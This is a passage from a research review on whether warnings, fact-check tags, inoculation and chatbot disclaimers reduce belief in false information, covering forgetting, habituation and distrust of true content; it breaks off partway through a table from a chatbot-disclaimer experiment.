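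Blank and Launay also checked whether the warning damaged accurate memories. On questions where the account had misled people, correct answers rose 11.8 points, from 51.5% to 63.3%. On the other questions, they fell 3.3 points, from 74.7% to 71.4%, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. If these averages are right, then by the break-even rule the warning would improve overall accuracy whenever more than 22% of the questions concerned details the account got wrong. The threshold would be lower if the loss were only chance.

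Late warnings helped in these eyewitness studies but had no effect in the trivia experiments of Jalbert and colleagues. A likely reason is that eyewitnesses who doubted the written account after a warning could check it against their own memory of the slides or video. Participants reading trivia had no such memory, and being asked to judge each claim had already alerted them that some were false. Chatbot users can be in either position. A doctor who learns that a summary of a patient's notes may contain errors can compare it with the consultation she remembers, but someone who asked about an unfamiliar disease would have to check another source.

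### Whether specific warnings work better

The minibus experiment is not strong evidence for specific warnings, because the two warnings differed in more than specificity. The specific warning described the mistake students were about to make and told them not to make it. The general warning described a different problem, the publication of unchecked facts, and asked only for careful reading. A short instruction to ignore anything later retracted in the story might have worked as well as the specific warning.

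Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang repeated their analysis without the students who showed no sign of noticing the retraction. Among the rest, the general warning significantly reduced references to elderly passengers. The researchers could no longer detect an advantage for the specific warning, but the groups of 17 to 20 students were too small to rule one out. They suggest that the specific warning did more to help students mark the claim as false when the retraction arrived.

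Other comparisons provide less support for specific warnings. In their third experiment, Jalbert and colleagues told some participants that "some" claims were false and others that "half" were, and the more precise wording made no difference. Ecker and colleagues had predicted that a conflict of interest, which gives a reason to doubt a particular claim, would reduce reliance more than a vague history of false claims. When the source was a person, the vague charge reduced reliance slightly more, to an average of 4.71 compared with 5.09 for the conflict of interest. When the source was a news outlet, the difference was negligible.

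Blank and Launay sorted the warnings used across studies into four levels of specificity. At the lowest level, participants learned that the account of the event might contain errors, and at the next that it did. More specific warnings told them that nothing in the account was a correct answer to any test question, or pointed out the false detail itself. Specificity made no significant difference to participants' memory of the original event. It initially seemed to affect how often they accepted false details, but the effect disappeared when the researchers excluded one unusual study of children who had overheard rumours. Some levels had very few results, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage.

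Warnings seemed to work better when they explained why the errors were there. In three of the 25 papers, experimenters told participants before the memory test that they had planted false details, and explained the scientific reason. No significant misinformation effect remained in those studies. The advantage over other warnings was only marginally significant when Blank and Launay used more conservative assumptions. This kind of explanation is also hard to reproduce outside a laboratory, because a company can explain why language models make things up but can't tell users that it planted a known set of errors.

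Warnings that include an explanation can also reduce the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes statements seem truer. According to Jalbert and colleagues, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) found that simple warnings before the final judgements did not reduce it, whereas a detailed explanation of the effect with instructions for resisting it did. Mattavelli and colleagues call this evidence modest and note that the effect remained significant. As in the minibus experiment, the successful warning combined an explanation with instructions, so the results don't show which mattered.

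### Specific warnings that give away the answer

The most specific warning identifies the exact claim that is false. Wright (1993) gave participants such a warning in an eyewitness experiment, telling them that the woman they had watched did not have cereal with her breakfast. The misinformation effect almost disappeared. But people who follow such a warning don't need to judge the claim themselves.

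If readers believe a false headline less after a fact-checker labels it false, they have accepted the fact-checker's verdict, but they may be no better at judging an unlabeled headline. A trial that compares such a label with a general warning is therefore comparing two kinds of help, since only the general warning leaves readers to find the error themselves.

Higham, Blank and Luna (2017) separated general and specific warnings more carefully in *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence*. Forty-eight students looked at 15 slides of a staged murder and, after each one, read a description containing a false detail. For example, a description might call a two-storey house a bungalow. All the students then learned that the descriptions had contained errors. Half of them also received a test with red questions about the details that the descriptions had misstated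 and green questions about other details.

With only the general warning, students answered 78% of the ordinary questions correctly but 59% of the misleading ones. With the colours, they answered 75% and 71% correctly, and the misinformation effect was no longer significant. The general warning failed most clearly when students hadn't noticed that a description contradicted a slide. They got only 39% of those questions right, worse than guessing between the two options, and were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Students with coloured questions got 58% of such questions right. When students had noticed the contradiction, both groups answered at least 90% correctly.

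The colours may have partly revealed the answers, because each question offered only the true detail and the false one. A student who recognised "bungalow" and saw red ink could choose the other option without remembering the house. Higham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 44 students who had to write their own answers. The colours reduced the share of misleading questions on which students wrote the false detail from 25% to 13%, and increased the share on which they wrote the exact true detail from 38% to 47%. Students could not have learned the true detail from the red ink, so they must have searched their memories harder once they knew where to look.

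Specific warnings therefore have some advantage beyond giving people the answer. But that advantage depended on two conditions that are hard to meet outside the laboratory. The students had already seen the truth, and the colours were always right because the researchers had planted the errors. Blank and Launay make a similar point about courtrooms, where investigators usually don't know which details a witness has picked up from someone else. If they did, they could spot the false details in the testimony without warning the witness. Likewise, a company that knew which of its chatbot's answers were false would do better to correct them than to flag them.

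### Inoculation

Inoculation is meant to make a warning specific even when the false claims aren't known in advance. It combines a forewarning with an explanation of how people are misled. As in vaccination, people first see a weakened example of a misleading argument, along with its refutation, which should help them resist a stronger version later. Researchers can prepare people for one particular claim or for a technique that appears in many claims, such as quoting fake experts. The specific warning in the minibus experiment resembles an inoculation because it described a common reasoning error and gave examples before students read the story.

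Inoculation has the advantage of reaching people before the claim does, which was essential in Jalbert and colleagues' experiments. But it usually does less against a particular falsehood than a later correction. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* tested the two directly and found that both reduced people's reliance on misinformation, but correction worked better. Ecker and colleagues reach the same conclusion from earlier research on training people to recognise misleading arguments. Corrections have an advantage in this comparison because they tell people which claim is false.

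A fairer test of inoculation is whether people become better at judging claims that nobody has identified for them. The evidence described earlier is mixed. Specific tips for spotting AI-generated images slightly improved sensitivity, while the online game *Bad News* mostly just made players more sceptical.

It is difficult to inoculate people against false outputs from language models. A manipulative news post often has features that people can learn to recognise, such as a fake expert or an appeal to outrage, but a hallucinated answer may have none. Users can still learn which requests tend to produce errors, and so which answers to check, much as the red questions guided students in the eyewitness experiment. However, the red questions always concerned a detail that the descriptions had misled people about, whereas many of the citations and figures that a model supplies will be correct.

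## Whether warnings make people distrust true information

Some warnings make people believe both true and false information less. Jalbert and colleagues found this in trivia experiments, but their participants knew so little about the claims that they had little basis for doubting only the false ones. People are better able to judge news, because they may remember the event or notice that a story is implausible. Even so, researchers have found that general warnings often lower belief in true news too, though usually by a small amount.

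### A general warning compared with tags on headlines

Facebook has tried both specific and general warnings. In December 2016 it began to put a "Disputed" label on stories that fact-checkers had debunked, and the following April it put tips for spotting false news at the top of users' feeds. *Real Solutions for Fake News* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) tested versions of both in May 2017 by showing 2,561 Americans nine political headlines, three true and six false.

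Some participants first read a general warning modelled on Facebook's tips. Some saw tags on four of the six false headlines. Each tag read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" and named the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 to 4.

| | Change in rating of false headlines | Change in rating of true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
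| "Disputed" tag | −0.24 (tagged headlines) | No measurable change |
| "Rated false" tag | −0.34 (tagged headlines) | No measurable change |

Without any warning, participants judged 29% of the false headlines at least somewhat accurate. The "Disputed" tag cut that to 19% and the "Rated false" tag to 16%, without lowering ratings of true headlines. The general warning lowered ratings of true headlines slightly more than ratings of false ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of false headlines also had less room to fall, since they already averaged 1.96 on a scale that starts at 1.

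The general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by about the same amount whether or not the story suited the participant's politics. This counts against the idea that people mainly use such warnings as an excuse to dismiss news they dislike.

The general warning reduced belief in true headlines mainly among people who saw it without tags. Among those who also saw "Rated false" tags, the warning changed ratings of true headlines by only about +0.02. The tags may have shown suspicious readers which stories to doubt, so they doubted the others less. A chatbot's disclaimer usually appears without such tags, so its readers are more like the group that lost some belief in true headlines.

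Clayton and colleagues asked participants to judge political statements before showing them any headlines. They acknowledge that this may have made participants wary, in which case the general warning would have had less effect than in an ordinary news feed.

### False alarms about an accurate article

Clayton and colleagues suggest that the loss might be a form of the "tainted truth" effect from eyewitness research, in which people who learn that an account contains errors also reject its accurate details. Blank and Launay found only a small loss of this kind, which could have been due to chance.

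An online experiment with 434 Americans in April 2017 tested warnings about political news. Participants watched a four-minute video of speeches in the House of Representatives, answered some unrelated questions and then read a news article about the speeches. One version of the article reported 20 details accurately, another misreported 11 of them and a third was too vague to help. Some participants then saw a warning that some of the article's information was inaccurate. The warning was false for readers of the accurate version. Everyone then answered 20 questions about the video.

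The warning helped people who had read false details. Correct answers about those details rose from 46% to 52%, and the share of answers that repeated the article's error fell from 33% to 25%. But on details that the article had reported correctly, warned readers scored 68–70%, compared with 72–76% for unwarned readers. Warned readers scored lower in all three comparisons, by 8.4, 4.9 and 4.4 points, but only the largest difference was statistically significant.

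The warning also made readers of the accurate article less sure of what they had seen. Warned readers answered "none of the answers are correct" to about 15% of the questions, compared with about 7% for unwarned readers. The warned readers still did better than people who had read the vague article, who got 59% right, so the warning didn't make them discard the accurate article altogether.

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a meeting she attended is in a similar position, because the disclaimer is a false alarm whenever the summary is accurate. But the disclaimer says only that the model can make mistakes, whereas the warning in the experiment said that the article contained some. The milder disclaimer may cause less distrust of accurate summaries, but it may also do less to stop people accepting false ones.

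### Warnings about misinformation in general

News reports and public campaigns also warn people that misinformation is widespread, without referring to anything in particular. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect*, tested whether this makes accurate news seem less credible. They gave 1,305 Americans one of five things to read:

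- an article containing false claims
- the same article followed by a fact-check
- an article warning that misinformation is everywhere
- a public service message saying that people see relatively little misinformation
- an article about the restoration of a painting, as a control

Participants then rated the credibility of four true headlines. People who had read the warning rated them as less credible than did people who had read about the painting. So did people who had read the false article, but not those who had also read the fact-check. People who had read the reassuring message gave about the same ratings as the control group. Nobody read both the warning and the reassurance, so the experiment doesn't show whether one could undo the effect of the other.

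Van der Meer and colleagues used only true headlines because people mostly see accurate news. The results therefore show that the warning made people trust true headlines less, but they can't show whether it would also have led people to reject more false ones.

A larger experiment in 2022 measured both effects on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two mock Facebook posts containing a fact-check, tips on media literacy or news coverage of misinformation. The researchers tested each type in its usual form and in a form they redesigned to cause less distrust. Participants then rated two false and three true statements on a four-point scale.

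In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the false statements, and four lowered belief in the true ones. The usual news coverage of misinformation, the closest to a general warning, reduced ratings of false statements by 0.14 points and of true statements by 0.13. Fact-checks did much better, and a version that focused on the claim rather than on the politician who made it lowered ratings of false statements by 0.37, with no significant loss on true ones. But in Poland the same version lowered ratings of false statements by 0.29 and of true ones by 0.16. None of the posts had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were younger.

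Only the fact-checks shown to Americans improved discernment. In Poland, the usual news coverage made it worse. The redesigned posts did no better than the originals, even when they told people that misinformation is not widespread. The changes may have been too subtle, since more than a third of participants failed a question about what they had read. The reassuring post also gave no figures, though figures may not help. Van der Meer and colleagues cite a study in which statistics on how much misinformation people see made the problem seem worse. A company that published its chatbot's error rate might therefore alarm users even if the rate were low.

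People may also react differently to warnings depending on how much they already trusted the source. *Striking the balance between fake and real* compared generic warnings with topic-specific ones and found no overall effect on discernment. But some participants lost belief in accurate information, and their existing trust in the media was a key factor in how they responded.

### Labels on AI-written news

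People also lower their ratings when a label says only that AI wrote something. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. People wrote half of the headlines, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the full articles. Participants rated either how accurate each headline was or how likely they were to share it, on a six-point scale.

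The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points, with a similar drop for true and false headlines. Mislabeling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points. Altay and Gilardi put the average effect of the AI label at 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label, so people did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". When no headline had a label, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the human ones.

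The second experiment had participants from the United States and Britain, some of whom first read an explanation of the label. Ratings didn't fall significantly when the explanation said that AI had polished a journalist's text or had drafted an article from a journalist's sources. They fell by 0.08 points when it said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by 0.10 when people got no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see the label assume the whole process was automatic.

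Chatbot users know that AI wrote the entire answer, so some may already trust it less, and a disclaimer would then have less effect. This distrust would be no better than a disclaimer at separating true answers from false ones, since the participants lowered their trust in true and false headlines equally.

The labels did not reduce trust in unlabelled headlines or in the news generally. Doubt seems to spread less when a label marks specific items than when a warning covers everything.

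### The dispute over inoculation games

Whether inoculation avoids blanket distrust, as it should by teaching people which signs to look for, has been in dispute since 2023. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) re-analysed earlier trials of inoculation games and found that players called more items false, including true ones, but were no better at telling true from false.

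Their method uses the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which draws on the whole rating scale rather than a single cutoff. If people rate the reliability of news items from 1 to 7, researchers first count only items rated 1 as "judged false", then those rated 1 or 2, and so on up the scale. Each cutoff gives the share of false items that people caught and the share of true items that they wrongly called false.

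Plotting the share of false items people catch against the share of true items they wrongly reject produces a curve. People who only become more suspicious move along the same curve, catching more false items but also rejecting more true ones. People who get better at telling the items apart move to a higher curve, closer to the corner where they would catch every false item and reject no true ones. Unlike d′, this method doesn't assume that impressions of true and false items vary by the same amount.

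Four research teams also repeated an early trial of the game *Bad News*, using more true posts than the original did. In all four repeats, players believed fewer false posts, as in the original. But their belief in true posts fell by the same amount or nearly so. The game made players more inclined to call posts false without making them better at telling true posts from false ones.

Inoculation researchers have since replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more likely to reject news in general. Simchon and colleagues conclude that inoculation can be used widely without damaging trust in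 credible news.

Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments in that analysis came from the same extended research group. If the group tended to use false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, participants could improve on those items without improving on real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Stafford has no evidence of such a flaw. He praises the analysis for its open data and advance registration, and says it made him think inoculation is more likely to work.

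Stafford also cites the experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong as independent evidence that inoculation only makes people more sceptical. This evidence is weak because the researchers tested fact-checks, tips and news coverage rather than inoculation games or videos, and measured discernment rather than sensitivity. The four repetitions of the *Bad News* trial are a more direct challenge.

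Both sides' results could be right if they depend on the test items. Training in manipulation techniques should help when the false items use those techniques and the true ones don't. Otherwise, the training may only make people more suspicious in general. Even if Simchon and colleagues are right about news, their result may not extend to hallucinated answers, which often show no sign of manipulation.

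### When false information is rare

Even a small loss of belief in true information can outweigh a warning's benefit if people seldom encounter falsehoods. Van der Meer and colleagues cite estimates that misinformation makes up less than 1% of the news people see. They also describe a simulation by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in which small increases in acceptance of reliable news improved people's overall information more than reductions in acceptance of misinformation did. Acerbi and colleagues therefore recommend more effort to build trust in reliable news.

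When false items are rare, a small drop in acceptance of true items can cancel a warning's benefit. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 news items are false, and people accept 29% of the false ones, as Clayton and colleagues' unwarned participants did. A perfect warning would prevent about three false beliefs per 1,000 items. If it also made people 0.3 percentage points less likely to accept the 990 true items, it would cause about three wrongful rejections.

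Clayton and colleagues' results show how a real warning compares. Their general warning cut ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12, so the break-even error rate is 0.12/(0.08 + 0.12), or 60%. In the experiment itself, six of the nine headlines were false, so the warning did slightly more good than harm. In almost any real news feed it would do more harm than good, unless accepting a false story was much worse than doubting a true one:

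| Share of items that are false | How many times worse accepting a false item must be |
|---|---|
| Two in three (the experiment) | 0.75 |
| One in three | 3 |
| 13.9% (October voting questions) | 9 |
| 5.1% (all election questions) | 28 |
| 1% | 149 |

These figures are rough. Moving both estimates by one standard error in the warning's favour lowers the break-even rate to 42% and the last number in the table to 72. The calculation also treats any fall in a rating as lost belief, although a reader who moves from "very accurate" to "somewhat accurate" still believes the headline. The tags did not measurably reduce belief in true headlines, so by the same rule they would be worthwhile at almost any error rate, provided the fact-checkers were right.

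The argument from rarity is weaker for chatbots than for news because chatbots make more errors. Stafford quotes a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, in which 20% of AI assistants' answers about the news had major accuracy problems and 45% had at least one significant problem. Those figures are from 2025 and count answers rather than individual claims. But even an error rate of 45% is below the 60% that Clayton and colleagues' general warning needed.

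### How far the results apply to chatbots

Warnings about language models do not always cause blanket distrust. Nahar and colleagues tested a warning on model-generated text and found no loss of belief in true answers. There are also several reasons to expect chatbot users to behave differently from participants in news experiments.

Participants in Clayton and colleagues' experiment rated headlines that the researchers chose, with no news outlet named. Chatbot users have chosen their source and may have used it for months. That experience may influence them more than a warning does, so a warning could do less damage to their trust in true answers, but also protect them less from false ones. New users, with less experience, may react more like the participants in the news experiments.

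Users can also respond to a warning by asking the chatbot fewer questions. If a warned person avoids a chatbot that would have answered correctly, she misses a true answer, just as if she had read and rejected it. Experiments in which everyone rates the same items can't detect this loss, or the benefit when someone who avoids the chatbot finds a better source.

The error rate varies by subject too, whereas a general notice is the same for every question. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of questions about established facts wrong and 30% of questions about local voting rules. If a notice reduces people's acceptance of all answers equally, they will reject 49 additional true answers for every additional false one on established facts, but 2.3 on voting rules. If 90% of questions are about established facts and the rest are about voting rules, the overall ratio is about 20 to 1.

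A warning displayed only with questions about voting rules would avoid most of that distrust of true answers, though people would still reject some of them. The company would need to know only which subjects the chatbot gets wrong most often. That is easier than checking each answer, although error rates can change whenever the company updates the model.

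## How long the effect of a warning lasts

A warning can lose its effect because people forget it, or because they see it so often that they respond to it less and less, which is called habituation. Forgetting is the main risk for a briefing, which staff may attend months before they need it. Users don't have to remember a disclaimer that appears under every chatbot answer, but they are more likely to become habituated to it.

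Most trials of chatbot disclaimers last a single session, so they measure only how people react to a new notice. Studies of other warnings have followed people for weeks after they were warned about false news, and as they repeatedly saw computer security warnings.

### Forgetting which claims were false

In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) tested how long people remember a warning about a particular story. They showed 541 Americans 15 headlines, three of which they had invented. All the participants learned that those three were made up, but at different times. One group had to click through a warning that covered the headline, another saw the warning in a box below it, and a third saw it on the next page, after rating the headline's accuracy. Two weeks later, 429 of the participants rated the headlines again, this time without warnings.

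At first, people warned beforehand rated the invented headlines lower on a five-point scale than people not yet warned, by 1.28 points when the story suited their politics and by 0.73 when it didn't. Two weeks later the gap averaged 0.14 points, which could have been due to chance. The comparison group had also been warned by then, so the small gap alone doesn't show that the warnings had stopped working. But people who had rejected the stories in the first session were now inclined to believe them, especially stories that favored their own side.

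At the end of the second survey, Grady and colleagues reminded participants that the headlines that had carried warnings were false. Participants still judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented stories to be true. According to the paper's *Online Supplemental Materials* (2021), 63% of those who had seen the warning before the headline believed that the e-cigarette company Juul had sought teenagers for focus groups, compared with 65% of those who had seen it after. Ratings of true headlines did not change with the type of warning or with time, so the warnings had not caused lasting distrust of accurate news.

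Psychologists call this rise in belief the sleeper effect. People remember a claim but stop connecting it with their reason for doubting it. In the group that saw the warning first, participants who were surer they had seen a headline before believed it more. One in five participants also reported seeing at least one of the invented stories outside the survey, which was impossible. A chatbot user who reads an invented statistic with a flag beside it could likewise remember the number two weeks later and forget the flag.

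Grady and colleagues warned every group in their own experiment, but they also re-analysed an experiment by Pennycook, Cannon and Rand that included an unwarned group. After a week, people who had seen warning tags believed false headlines as much as people who had not. The tags had made so little difference in the first session that the experiment could easily have missed any remaining effect.

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test with an unwarned group in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. The 2,683 participants read 18 true and 18 false headlines. Depending on the group, a tag reading "true" or "false" appeared immediately before, alongside or immediately after each headline. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines without tags.

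Compared with no tags, tags shown after the headline reduced errors by 25.3%, and tags shown alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased errors by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a tag shown after people have judged a headline works as feedback, which they remember better if it surprises them. People who know in advance that a headline is false may not read it closely enough to remember it as false.

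Most of the advantage of later tags over simultaneous ones came from their effect on true headlines. The two kinds of tag reduced belief in false headlines by similar amounts, 0.12 and 0.08 points on a four-point scale. To get the full benefit, a chatbot company would have to confirm correct answers as well as flag false ones, which requires a reliable check of every answer.

Grady and colleagues found that the effect of a warning shown beforehand held up slightly better than that of one below the headline, whereas Brashier and colleagues found the reverse. Grady and colleagues made participants click through the warning and tagged only three headlines, which may have made each tag more memorable. Neither team found that warning people in advance gave strong protection a week or two later.

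### Forgetting a lesson

Tips and inoculation require people to remember only a few rules, rather than a verdict on each claim. For *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (2020), researchers gave Americans Facebook's ten tips for spotting false news. One tip is to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable are probably false.

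Of the people who had just been offered the tips, 24% judged a false headline accurate, compared with 32% of those who had not. A median of 20 days later, the figures were 29% and 33%. Ratings of mainstream headlines fell slightly at first, by 0.05 points on a four-point scale, but the researchers could no longer detect that drop in the second survey.

By the break-even rule, the tips were initially worthwhile if more than about 19% of headlines were false. In the later results, the loss on mainstream headlines was about 0.03 points and the reduction on false ones was 0.08, which raises the threshold to about 27%. The 27% figure is uncertain because the loss on mainstream headlines was too small to distinguish from zero, but it suggests that the benefit of a warning can fade at least as quickly as the distrust it causes.

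The researchers also tested similar tips in India. In an online sample of mostly highly educated people, the tips improved discernment by less than half as much as in the United States, and the gain had disappeared by the second survey. In a face-to-face survey in a largely rural area, the tips had no measurable effect even at first.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly the effects of three forms of inoculation fade, in five experiments with 11,759 participants. The three forms were a written message that prepared people for a misleading petition about whether scientists agree on the causes of global warming, the online game *Bad News*, and a short video about the use of emotional language to manipulate people.

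The table gives the effects of the inoculations in standard deviations and the effects of Facebook's tips in points on the four-point scale. Each percentage is the share of the original effect that remained.

| Lesson and what researchers measured | Straight away | 8–9 days later | About 3–4 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message: belief that climate scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.38 (52%) | 0.28 (38%) |
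| *Bad News* game: doubt about misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (31%), not significant | Not significant |
| Video: telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.30 | – | 0.23 (78%) |
| Facebook's tips, United States: doubt about false headlines | 0.20 | – | 0.08 (41%) |
| Facebook's tips, United States: discernment | 0.15 | – | 0.05 (34%) |

The message lost almost half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. Maertens and colleagues note that this resembles a forgetting curve, which is steepest at the start. The message's effect may have lasted better than the game's because the message concerned a single fact, which people then had to defend, whereas the game taught six techniques that players had to recognise in unfamiliar posts. The game's score covers only misleading posts, so it can't be used to distinguish better judgement from distrust of all posts.

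About nine days after the original lesson, Maertens and colleagues gave some participants a booster. For the video they compared three kinds:

- repeating the original video
- a video that reminded people of the danger of misinformation without explaining again how to recognise it
- a video that explained again how to recognise manipulative language but left out the danger

After 29 days, the effect on discernment was 0.44 standard deviations with the video that explained again what to look for, compared with 0.23 without a booster, 0.25 with the repeated video and 0.26 with the reminder of the danger. The reminder of the danger did not even make people more motivated to resist misinformation. A chatbot's disclaimer resembles that reminder, since it repeats that errors occur without explaining how to recognise them.

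Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long inoculation lasts depends mainly on memory, but some of their booster results don't fit this. Repeating the video improved memory of the lesson at least as much as the new explanation did, yet hardly improved discernment. A second version of the game also improved players' memory without a significant effect on their ratings a month later. People may need to remember a lesson to use it, but some participants apparently remembered it without applying it.

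### How testing makes a lesson last

Researchers usually measure how long a lesson lasts by retesting people, but the retests can make it last longer. In the three experiments in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), participants played either *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated the reliability of news headlines. In the first experiment, with 151 people, the researchers repeated the test at regular intervals, and the effect of *Bad News* remained stable for at least three months. In the second, with 194 people and no regular tests, the effect faded and was no longer significant after two months.

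Participants in the first experiment might have remembered their earlier answers. The third experiment tested whether this or the proportion of fake to real items explained the lasting effect, and found that neither did.

A more likely explanation is that a test makes people recall the lesson and practise it. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, found that a test straight after the lesson strengthened people's memory of it. They argue that a lesson cannot last unless people rehearse and apply it. This is consistent with the video experiments of Maertens and colleagues, in which the video's effect tended to lose significance within two weeks but lasted 29 days in an experiment where everyone took a test right after watching.

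The lasting effects in the table are therefore probably larger than those of a notice that people only read. The Americans who received Facebook's tips also had some practice, because they rated headlines immediately afterwards. The participants who read the climate message are closer to ordinary readers, because Maertens and colleagues tested different groups at each interval.

Ordinary use of a chatbot provides few such tests. A user who checks an answer and finds an invented citation gets a vivid reminder that the model makes mistakes. Users learn nothing from errors they don't notice, and after a long run of correct answers they may decide that the disclaimer doesn't matter.

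### Habituation to security warnings

Information systems researchers have studied habituation most closely in computer security, where browsers and phones show people the same kinds of warning for years. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), describe habituation as an unconscious comparison. People form a mental model of the first warning, and their brains respond less to later warnings that match it.

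In the first experiment, 15 people had their brains scanned and their eyes tracked once a day for five consecutive days. Each day they saw 160 images of security warnings mixed with ordinary software screens, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between four versions, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom.

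Activity in the visual processing areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated within a day. The average number of points in an image where participants' eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the visual areas dropped dramatically by the second time people saw a warning.

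People don't normally see 160 security warnings in half an hour, and they may still obey a warning that they look at less. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students had to download and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data.

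The students saw fewer than five app permission lists a day, and about a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission. At the start, the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

Forgetting can't easily explain the decline. All the students had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions before they began, and at the end they still rated their concern about those permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for harmless ones. They knew what to avoid and were worried about it, but paid less attention to the lists they needed to read to know when to refuse.

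The researchers' statistical model gives a rate for this loss. It works with the odds of refusing a risky app, the chance of refusing it divided by the chance of installing it. A refusal rate of 87% is odds of 6.7 to 1. Each additional warning with a fixed look cut the odds by about 2.7%, and each one with a changing look by about 1.2%. The average student saw 71 warnings in three weeks:

fixed look: 6.7 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1, or about 50% refused

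changing look: 6.7 × 0.988⁷¹ ≈ 2.8, or about 74% refused

These figures are close to the observed 55% and 76%. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would encounter its disclaimer 71 times in about a week, but the same rate may not apply. The students had to accept or reject each list before they could continue. A disclaimer sits below the text box and requires no response, so people probably pay less attention to it from the start.

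### Alarm fatigue and varying a warning's look

Habituation may not be the only reason the students became careless. The researchers had made sure that all the apps were safe, so a student who ignored a warning suffered no harm and could have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to disregard alarms because so many have needed no response. It would help explain why the refusal rate fell by 11 points even when the warnings kept changing, since a new colour or animation does not make a warning more credible.

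Vance and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Krol and colleagues in which 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download. More than half of those who ignored it said they did so because they saw warnings every day. Chatbot disclaimers are likely to cause the same reaction because most of the answers they accompany are correct.

Changing the look of a disclaimer might restore some attention to it, but would probably help less than it did in the app store. The students' warnings contained information specific to each app, so a student who read one carefully could make the right decision. Users can't tell from a disclaimer which outputs are false, so renewed attention to it could bring back distrust of all outputs along with whatever protection it offers.

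Showing a notice less often is another way to keep it noticeable. In the app experiment, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that students would refuse the next risky app, though this result was only just significant. But users can forget a notice during longer breaks, and the climate message lost almost half its effect in eight days. These results suggest showing reminders every few days rather than under every answer, although neither Vance and colleagues nor Maertens and colleagues compared different schedules.

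A constant disclaimer could also weaken more specific warnings that look like it. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, described by Vance and colleagues, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. If a chatbot's usual "can make mistakes" message changes to a notice that a particular answer has no source, regular users may not notice unless the new message also looks different or appears somewhere else.

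## Tests of the standard chatbot disclaimer

Studies of headlines, trivia and app permissions provide only indirect evidence about chatbot disclaimers. A few research teams have tested a disclaimer directly by showing a model's answers to some people with a notice and to others without one. In some trials the notice improved people's judgement a little, and in others it had no measurable effect. No trial lasted longer than one survey or university assignment.

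### Judging answers with and without a notice

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a warning on true and false answers to the same questions. They had GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT, answer 54 general-knowledge questions correctly. They then prompted it to rewrite its answers as part of a game, once with subtle fabrications (minor hallucinations) and once with obvious ones (major hallucinations). For example, the true answer gave Napoleon's height as 5 feet 6.5 inches, the minor hallucination as 5 feet 4 inches, and the major one as 7 feet 2 inches.

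Each of the 419 American participants read 18 answers, six of each kind, and never saw two versions of the same answer. For 212 of them, every answer carried the tag "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which resembled ChatGPT's own notice at the time. Participants could like, dislike or share each answer, and then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. In the table, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as accepting the answer.

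| | Average rating, no tag | Average rating, tag | Accepted, no tag | Accepted, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 4.00 | 72.5% | 72.1% |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 | 50.1% | 45.8% |
| Major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 | 27.3% | 22.7% |

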